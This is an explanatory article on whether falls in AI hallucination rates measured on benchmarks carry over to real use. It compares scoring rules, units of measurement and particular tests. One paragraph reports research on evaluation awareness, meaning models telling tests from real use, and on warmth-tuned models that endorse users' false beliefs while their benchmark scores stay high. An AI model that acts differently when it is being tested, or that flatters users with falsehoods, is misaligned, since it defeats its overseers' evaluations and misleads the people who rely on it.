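# External validity of AI hallucination benchmarks: do laboratory gains hold in real-world use?

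## What a hallucination test measures, and what external validity asks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build text one piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Some of the resulting statements are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers use the term hallucination for a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its source. Developers measure how often models hallucinate by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used mainly to compare models.

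Developers often announce that a new model has a lower hallucination rate than its predecessor on the same test. A hospital or law firm considering the model needs to know the field rate, which is how often a deployed product hallucinates in actual use. Whether a fall in the test rate brings a similar fall in the field rate is a question of external validity, which is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Answering it first requires knowing what the test rate measures.

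### False, unfaithful, or both

Hallucination covers two kinds of error. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material the user supplied. One sentence often contains both errors. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. But an answer can also be factually correct and unfaithful to the text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year.

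A quiz without documents tests the first kind of error and a summarising task tests the second, so a model may improve on one without improving on the other. Even tests that check the same kind of text define hallucination differently. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference material contradicts it or doesn't support it. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), from the financial research company NashNova, tests AI agents (models that can search and use tools) on 230 requests from real users. It uses a much narrower rule, counting a claim as hallucinated only if nothing the agent retrieved or calculated supports it and outside evidence also refutes it. Under that rule, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, hallucinated in 0.9% of its responses. But 14.78% of its claims were true statements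 that nothing it had retrieved supported, and a strict test of faithfulness would have counted those against the model. The narrow rule also doesn't count errors that the agent copies from a faulty source.

### Claims, answers and questions

The hallucination rate depends even more on the unit counted than on the definition used. Das and colleagues tested systems that search a collection of legal texts and pass the passages they find to a model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). On questions about the GDPR, the European data-protection law, GPT-5 with a keyword search had a claim-level hallucination rate of 1.5%, meaning that 1.5% of its individual factual claims were wrong. The response-level rate, the share of whole answers with at least one error, was 20.1% for the same answers. Mixtral, an older open model, had a claim-level rate of 3.4% with the same search, more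 than twice GPT-5's, but the same response-level rate.

Answer length explains much of this. If each claim were independently wrong with probability p, an answer with n claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives about 24% for GPT-5, which averaged 17.9 claims per answer, and about 30% for Mixtral, which averaged 10.1. Both observed figures are lower because errors cluster in some answers and answers vary in length, but the formula shows why a more accurate model can produce flawed answers just as often if it makes more claims in each one. The spread is wider still in AgenticFinBench. Across 18 combinations of model and software, between 0.03% and 2.38% of all claims were hallucinated, while between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim.

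A developer could therefore cut the response-level rate by making answers shorter. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that asking two instruction-tuned open models to keep answers to 256 tokens (very roughly 200 words) cut the share of hallucinated responses from 83.6% to 12.3% for one and from 72.8% to 14.8% for the other, with no change to the models themselves. Part of such a gain comes from giving the reader fewer facts.

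Tests with short answers usually count questions, and the error rate depends on whether the denominator includes abstentions. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, abstains on 40 (declines to answer or says that it does not know) and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong. Its error rate is 12% of all questions, or 20% of the questions it attempted. A scoring rule that gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer also rewards guessing. So a claim such as "half as many hallucinations" means little unless the developer states the unit and how abstentions were counted.

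### What a score can support

Construct validity, a concept related to external validity, is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, points out that validity applies to the claim someone draws from a score as much as to the test itself. The brief distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. "This model got 5% of these trivia questions wrong" is a claim about a criterion, and the test result is enough to support it. "This model is truthful" is a claim about a construct and needs much more evidence. "Our customers will see 70% fewer errors" is a claim about another setting. The trivia test could be a poor measure of general truthfulness and still predict very well how the model will perform in a trivia app.

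External validity is whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, a definition that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes from a 2002 work by Shadish and colleagues. For hallucination, the "treatment" is the switch from the old model to the new one. A benchmark gain is a measure of what medicine calls efficacy, which is how well a treatment works in a controlled trial. Effectiveness is how well it works in routine care, where patients and clinics may differ from those in the trial.

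A hallucination test can differ from real-world use in five ways: the mix of tasks, the product around the model, the user, the scoring and the date. Simple arithmetic can adjust only for the mix of tasks.

### The mix of tasks

Let w_k be the share of task k in everything people ask of a model, and r_k the error rate on that task. The overall rate is then a weighted average:

R = Σ w_k r_k

A benchmark has weights too, whether or not its designers chose them with a real population of users in mind. The numbers in the following example are invented.

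| Task | Share of test | Share of field use | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts from memory | 80% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Questions about a supplied document | 10% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Drafting and editing | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The overall rate falls from 17.5% to 5.3% with the test's weights, a cut of 70%, but from 8.5% to 6.2% with the field's weights, a cut of 27%. The developer who announces the 70% cut has reported it correctly. The two cuts differ only because the tasks are weighted differently, since each task's rate is the same in the field as in the test.

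Like any proportional cut in R, the 27% is an average of the cuts on each task, weighted by each task's share of the old model's errors. Errors on obscure facts fell by 75%, and they made up 91% of the old model's errors under the test's weights but only 24% under the field's. As long as the task-level rates carry over, the field cut must lie between the smallest task-level cut (here zero) and the largest (75%), and it can be larger than the test's figure. If the two sets of weights were swapped, the gain would be 27% on the test and 70% in use. There is therefore no general law that laboratory gains shrink in use. A developer who published error rates for each task would let buyers apply their own weights.

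Hallucination rates vary enough between tasks to matter. In AgenticFinBench, the average share of responses with a hallucinated claim rose from 12.2% on simple look-ups to 19.6% on the most complex requests, although only ten of the 230 questions were simple look-ups.

### When the error rates themselves move

The other four differences are harder to deal with because they change r_k. A model that errs on 8% of document questions in the test may err on 3% or 15% elsewhere.

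Most people use a model through a product that includes a search tool, a store of documents and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service. *AgenticFinBench* tested three models in each of three such software shells. The choice of shell accounted for 28.6% of the variation in how many claims were true but unsupported, and the choice of model for 8.8%. For the overall quality score, both shares were small and the model mattered slightly more. A shell can affect the results by changing how often a model uses its tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered without a recorded tool call in 56.5% of cases inside one shell and 5.7% inside another. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared finished products on questions about supplied documents. It found hallucinations in 2 of 15 responses (13%) from Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from its sources,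 compared with 6 of 15 (40%) from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 (40%) from Gemini. With so few responses, chance could account for much of the gap.

Hallucination rates can also depend on the user. Das and colleagues sorted their questions by the kind of person who might ask them. On Luxembourg's civil code, a small Llama model with keyword search hallucinated in 26.2% of its answers to questions typical of legal experts and in 80.0% of its answers to questions typical of ordinary citizens. GPT-5 with the same search did worse on the experts' questions (11.7%, against 2.9% on the citizens'). The exact figures are unreliable because the citizens' group held only 35 questions and the users were personas. Still, if different models can do worse with different groups, a developer cannot correct for the user with one fixed factor.

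A benchmark's grader, usually another language model, may also judge correctness by a standard that users do not share. The clearest example comes from programming. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that software project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. A hallucination grader could likewise accept answers that users would reject, or it could be too strict and mark down a harmless rounding.

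The date of a test is easy to overlook, but facts change, so AgenticFinBench specifies that a word such as "latest" refers to the moment of each response. Users' language also changes, and developers update their models. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds a difficulty particular to chatbots, because what a user types next depends on the model's last answer and the design of the interface. A new model can therefore change the questions users ask as well as the answers they receive, so a record of past conversations does not determine the distribution of future ones.

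### From errors to harm

Suppose someone did know the field rate exactly. It would still not tell them how much damage the errors do. That depends also on the volume of use, on whether the user catches the error, and on what an uncaught error costs. For N responses, with d_k the share of errors on task k that users catch and c_k the average cost of one they miss, expected harm is

H = N Σ w_k r_k (1 − d_k) c_k

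In the invented example, at a million responses a month, the old model makes 85,000 errors in the field and the new one 62,000. If the better model attracts twice the use, it makes 124,000. (Some of the new users would otherwise have relied on something worse, so more errors need not mean more harm.) Checking matters as much. If users caught half of the old model's errors, they missed 42,500. If they relax and catch only 30% of the new model's, they miss 43,400 at the original volume, which erases the gain. This tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage it.

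Yu, Engelmann and colleagues do a similar calculation with real inputs in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They start with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark of requests for copyrighted material. They multiply it by the share of such adversarial queries in real use (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to legal action (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is a liability on the order of $10,000 a year. The estimate is rough, and they offer it as an illustration. But the benchmark supplied only one of the five inputs, and a tenfold error in any of them would change the result tenfold.

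### The case against benchmarks, and for them

The same paper mainly reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. By Yu and colleagues' count, 81% test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, 79% reduce the result to a pass-or-fail proportion, 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges, and 89% run on fixed data. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as indicative. Their examples are mostly about toxicity, bias and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so the percentages do not describe hallucination tests. But hallucination tests often have a similar design, with a fixed list of questions, one turn each, and every error counted as equal.

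Their remedy for the pass-or-fail habit is to multiply each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real conversations, which is the same weighted average as before. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, a ratio of about two. After weighting by real prevalence, the ratio is about six. A further suggestion, to treat benchmark failure rates as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, fits hallucination badly because designers of factual tests often deliberately pick hard questions. The test rate can then be well above the field rate, as it is for the old model in the invented example (17.5% against 8.5%).

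Bengio and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They call this an "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use, and no test can anticipate every way a system might fail. For the second reason, they cite a study of models that researchers had retrained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is known as evaluation awareness. Their conclusion still allows that tests may have some predictive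 value, however, and the press release for their report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists hallucinations among the failures that "have become less common".

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) goes further, arguing from 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the outcomes people want. Such cases can show that a gap between benchmark success and outcomes exists, but not how common it is.

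Despite these criticisms, there are practical reasons to use benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so some sample has to stand in for the rest. Even *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues' review of about 110 mostly critical studies, notes that people value benchmarks as cheap and quick enough for developers to run repeatedly while they build a model. Anyone with access to the items and the model can repeat the test. A benchmark also puts identical questions to both models, which almost never happens in field data. If users bring harder questions to a better model, its hallucination rate in the field can rise even though it is more accurate than the other model on every question. According to Stanford HAI, methods that did better on ImageNet, a famous image-recognition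 benchmark, also tended to produce better models for other tasks.

That last argument concerns rankings more than rates, and it is reasonable to hope that rankings hold up better on new questions. Das and colleagues checked this by giving six of their eight systems 142 new questions written by an independent legal expert. They conclude that the main trends held up, which is fair for most of the systems. The Llama systems did badly again and the GPT-4 systems did well. But GPT-5 with keyword search, which had the lowest response-level hallucination rate on the civil code at 8.3%, hallucinated in 33.8% of its answers to the 71 new questions on the same code. That put it level with one of the Llama systems.

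## Question-answering benchmarks: how scoring and difficulty change the result

Laboratory tests of hallucination disagree with one another. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% without web search on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics. It also reports that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode averages 64.8% on HalluHard, which asks for long answers with citations on harder subjects. Most such disagreement comes from how designers score the answers and how hard they make the questions.

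### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

SimpleQA, a 2024 test from OpenAI, consists of short factual questions, each with one undisputed answer that should not change over time. Each response is scored as right, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to compare an older small model, o4-mini, with a newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

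*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, argues that such leaderboards help hallucinations persist. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the analysis predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays at this stage.

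Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But developers tune their models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is therefore better for the score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that if two models were identical except that one admitted when it was unsure and the other always guessed, the guesser would score higher. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

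A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer carries no penalty (k = 0), any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Designers can set a penalty so that answering is worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence. A penalty of one point puts this threshold at 50%, three points at 75% and nine points at 90%. OpenAI also suggests partial credit for expressing uncertainty where appropriate. If an abstention earns c points, the threshold rises to (k + c) / (1 + k), so a one-point penalty with 0.2 points for abstaining gives 60%.

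In the SimpleQA example, o4-mini would score 24 − 75k out of 100 and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 − 26k. The two are equal when k is about 0.04, which means that deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. The size of its lead depends on the measure:

| Measure on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 24% | 22% | −8.3% |
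| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% | −65.3% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 75.8% | 54.2% | −28.5% |

The newer model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Per hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more but got only two more right. If the two models knew the same facts, about 4% of those extra guesses were correct. But when the newer model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time. Most of the 65% cut in errors comes from declining to answer, and it will carry over to real use only if the model also declines there.

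Abstention on short benchmark questions may not carry over to longer answers. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained substantially more on short questions than in long, open-ended answers. Someone who asks for a two-page briefing will usually get two pages, however low the model's confidence in individual sentences. Abstaining also leaves the user to find the answer elsewhere, which an error rate doesn't measure.

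Kalai and colleagues make a good case that accuracy scores reward guessing. It is harder to say how much of today's hallucination this incentive causes. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain on half of SimpleQA while most leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. OpenAI argues in its post that one good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

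### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, bases 10% of its overall ranking on accuracy on a test called AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucination on the same test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The models answer the test's questions from memory, without search or other tools.

*AA-Omniscience*, by Artificial Analysis, describes the first version of the benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business, law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore carries a one-point penalty, and answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the original paper,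 Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the same version, 44.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, and the name is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. Right answers don't enter into it. If a is the share of questions the model got right and h is this hallucination rate, the share of all questions it got wrong is

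e = h(1 − a)

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a reported hallucination rate of 86%. That rate means the model gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not get right, or about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43%). A buyer who took 86% for the share of all questions answered wrongly would overstate the problem more than twofold. The rate is still a poor result, which *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* describes as difficulty in distinguishing between what the model does and does not know.

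Where Artificial Analysis gives both accuracy and the headline score, the share of wrong answers can also be calculated by subtracting the headline score from accuracy. In the table below, figures with ≈, all ranges and the last column are calculated from the published numbers. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Version of AA-Omniscience | Model | Right | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
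|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| v1, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 50–65% | 13–60% | 6–21% |
| v1, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | ≈73% | 24% |
| v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | ≈69% | 22% |
| v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 54–66% | 14–53% | 6–18% |
| v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | ≈59% | 11% | 5% |

The ranges come from the published top-three lists. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was not among the three most accurate models, so its accuracy was at most 65%. It was also not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates, so its rate was at least 13%. Given its headline score of 44, it must have answered between 6% and 21% of questions incorrectly, well below GPT-5.5's 37%.

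The rows for v1 and v1.1 are not directly comparable. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models score lower as a result, although the models themselves have not changed. (Fable 5.1 is an exception; its headline score rose from 43 to 46.) Vectara, which tests how faithfully models summarise documents, has also replaced its dataset with a larger and much harder one. A newspaper that compared this year's rate with last year's without checking the version could wrongly report that hallucination had increased.

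Version 1.1 has a different leader on each of its three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest headline score (54). Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), so it was wrong on at most 4% of all questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true for a quiz player but is unlikely for a pharmacist.

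The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and answers the other ten partially or not at all. If Anthropic taught it the answers to five of those ten, its hallucination rate would go from 69% to 81%, because the same 22 errors would be divided by the 27 questions it didn't get right instead of 32. A model can also have a low rate without being a useful source of facts. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the first version, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Of the questions it didn't get right, it declined or only partly answered 99%.

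Artificial Analysis has good evidence that its scores depend little on the particular questions it chose. It publishes some questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. If developers had trained their models on the published questions, the public scores should have been noticeably higher. The result also means that a model's score carries over almost perfectly to new questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show how well the model would work for a law firm that gives it a search tool and a folder of contracts.

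### HalluHard: does the cited source support the claim?

HalluHard comes closer to that kind of use. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions concern well-known papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half obscure ones with between 5 and 30. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Fan and colleagues instruct the model under test to cite a source for every factual claim.

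For non-coding questions, the grader, also a language model, picks out individual claims and looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist as described or does not support it. For coding questions, the grader marks the whole response as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search, the lowest of any model in the paper, and 60.0% without it. Web search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. These averages combine claim-level rates in three subjects with a response-level rate in coding. In the three claim-level subjects alone, the average for Opus 4.5 fell by more, from 71.5% to 30.6%.

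The benefit of search varied a great deal by subject:

| HalluHard, hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

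Search halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in coding but did not reduce it in law, whereas it reduced Opus 4.5's rate in law but not in coding. The two small increases could easily be due to chance, given about 1,500 claims or 600 responses per cell. Even so, a single estimate of the effect of search would not have predicted all four rows for either model.

Search also changed the mix of remaining errors. On the research questions, it cut false references in Opus 4.5's answers from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, a drop of more than four-fifths. Claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. This group includes nearly all the false references, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Excluding those leaves claims that cite a real source for something it does not contain, which fell by about half, from about 45% of all claims to about 23%.

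The errors that remain with search are harder for a user to catch. A user can catch a false reference by looking it up, but has to read the paper to find that a real source never reported the finding it is cited for. About 54% of Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims on the research questions cited a real source without search, compared with about 76% with search. A reader who checks only that each source exists would therefore miss half as many errors with search as without it. This is a real gain, but smaller than the fall in the overall rate from 84.0% to 29.6% suggests.

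Some of this may be specific to the test set-up. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A product that can read PDFs might do better. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, and Fan and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the difference between the two models. An encyclopedia entry is easier to report correctly than the details of a paper, but a scientist might prefer the paper.

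The grader is reasonably good, but it was checked on only about 120 claims from ten responses, all in the research subject. It agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. As with AgenticFinBench's true but unsupported claims, a claim can fail HalluHard's test and still be true, so the 60% is not an estimate of how much of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false.

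In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came back later. In coding the rate fell, apparently because users' requests narrow from building something to fixing one function. A single-turn test would have missed both effects, giving too low a rate for a research assistant and too high a rate for a coding assistant.

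The amount of reasoning also changed GPT-5.2's result on the legal questions. Its rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across settings. The result a developer reports for its best setting may therefore not apply to most customers, who use the default.

### Are hard tests too unrepresentative to be useful?

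One objection to HalluHard and AA-Omniscience is that their designers deliberately chose hard questions. Most people don't ask chatbots about papers with only a dozen citations, and they rarely demand a source for every claim from a model that cannot search. Artificial Analysis also dropped the questions that most models got right, so the error rate on AA-Omniscience partly reflects that decision.

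The percentages are certainly not real-world error rates, and an easy test can also barely distinguish between strong models. With web search, GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. SimpleQA's designers estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so faulty questions could account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%. If a new model made half as many real errors, the improvement would barely show in its score.

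The way designers select hard questions can also change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old and a new model each get 10% of questions wrong, and that half of each model's errors fall on the same questions. If a designer keeps only the questions the old model got wrong, the old model's error rate will be 100% and the new one's 50%, so the new model will seem to make half as many errors even though the two are equally accurate. HalluHard largely avoids this problem because it chose research papers by citation count and took medical questions from published guidelines, without first checking which ones a particular model failed. Dropping questions that most models answer correctly is also safer than keeping only those that one model got wrong.

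Obscurity seems a fair kind of difficulty to test. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared questions about little-known artworks and papers with questions about ones they had made up. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate about the obscure ones. Their explanation is that the training data contains traces of an obscure paper, so a guess has some chance of being right, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument. A test built on invented names would make models look more cautious than they are with the obscure but real things that a researcher or lawyer might ask about.

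Hard tests in different formats can still produce different results for the same models. FACTS, a set of tests from Google, scores models separately on facts from memory, on web search and on supplied documents. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right from memory and Claude Opus 4.5 only 30.6%, a gap of 46 points. The gap shrank to 11 points with search (83.8% against 73.2%) and to 7 on supplied documents (69.0% against 62.1%). On HalluHard without search, Opus 4.5 was slightly ahead, with a hallucination rate of 60.0% against Gemini 3 Pro's 61.9%. Abstention may explain part of the memory gap on FACTS, since an accuracy score counts "I don't know" as a failure.

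Another weakness of the objection is that rare questions can cause most of the errors. If the error rate were 1% on ordinary claims, as on LongFact, and 64.8% on hard ones, as for GPT-5-thinking on HalluHard, then hard claims would cause 57% of all errors even if they made up only 2% of claims in real use. The overall error rate would be about 2.3%. If hard claims made up 5%, they would cause 77% of the errors. The two tests define an error differently, so this calculation is only an illustration. Under these assumptions, though, a developer who wanted to reduce errors in real use would do better to work on the hard questions, even though a typical user seldom asks one.

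## The GPT-5 series: benchmark gains and gains on real users' prompts

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested the new models for hallucination on several kinds of prompt, including some like those that ChatGPT's users write. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on safety tests that accompanied the release, compares the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with its predecessor, o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o. Gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer errors than o3 on one kind of prompt and 13% fewer on another.

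### The same models on different prompts

The largest gain came on two public benchmarks that require long answers. A language model wrote LongFact's questions, which call for detail about a particular person or place or about a broad concept. For FActScore, models write biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3 to list the factual claims in each answer, check them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and mark each one true, false or unsure. By this count, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse the web while answering.

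OpenAI also tested the models on SimpleQA without web access and, with browsing enabled, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It published the rates for the ChatGPT prompts in a chart.

| Prompts and measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Cut | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact and FActScore, wrong claims | – | – | over 80% | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT prompts, wrong claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 26% |
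| ChatGPT prompts, responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% |
| SimpleQA without search, wrong answers | 46% | 40% | 13% | 52% | 47% | 10% |

Web access can't explain the gap between the first row and the last, since the gain on LongFact and FActScore was just as large without it. The format of the answer is a likelier explanation. Each SimpleQA question asks for one fact, and gpt-5-thinking answered only slightly more of them correctly than o3 did (55% against 54%). Nearly all of its six-point drop in wrong answers came from declining to answer about 5% of the questions, which o3 almost never did. In a biography, a model can leave out a doubtful date without anyone noticing. A model that has learned to omit doubtful details will therefore improve much more on biographies than on single-fact questions.

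OpenAI also writes that it focused its training especially on open-ended factual questions and added LongFact and FActScore to measure the result. The biggest gain therefore came on the kind of prompt that OpenAI had worked on most, which is a reason not to expect an 80% cut on other kinds of prompts.

The smaller gains of gpt-5-main probably mattered more to most people, because OpenAI says this fast model answers most questions in ChatGPT. Software called a router chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model for each message, and smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Each person's gain depended on both their old model and their new one. If someone had always chosen o3 and their questions now went to gpt-5-main, the rate of wrong claims would have fallen from 12.7% to 9.6%, a cut of 24%. For someone who went from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking, the rate would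 have fallen by 65%.

### How much of the gain came from shorter answers?

On the ChatGPT prompts, both new models improved more at the response level than at the claim level. One reason is that the claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the response-level rate includes only answers with a major error.

The new models also made fewer correct claims per response. According to OpenAI's chart, the average fell from 7.7 with o3 to 7.2 with gpt-5-thinking, and from 6.8 with GPT-4o to 5.9 with gpt-5-main, a drop of 13%. If the error rates are averages over all claims, the average number of wrong claims per response fell from about 1.01 with GPT-4o to about 0.63 with gpt-5-main. This 38% drop is larger than the 26% drop in the share of claims that were wrong because gpt-5-main made fewer claims overall. For gpt-5-thinking, the same calculation gives a 70% drop in wrong claims per response,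 compared with 65% in the share of claims that were wrong, so making fewer claims explains little of its improvement.

### The grader, and why replayed prompts are not field data

For the ChatGPT prompts, the grader was a language model with web access. OpenAI had people judge some of the claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a person checking dozens of claims will miss some wrong dates.

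Still, 75% agreement is low for error rates this small. If the people and the grader had each marked 5% of the claims as wrong, they could have disagreed on at most 10% of them. They disagreed on 25%, so at least one of them must have marked 12.5% or more as wrong. Either the sample contained unusually doubtful claims, or one of them was much stricter than a rate of 4.5% would suggest. OpenAI does not say how it chose the claims, so the absolute rates are uncertain.

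The comparison between models is sturdier. Let p be a model's true rate of wrong claims, f the share of correct claims that the grader wrongly marks as errors, and m the share of errors that it misses. The measured rate is

f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p

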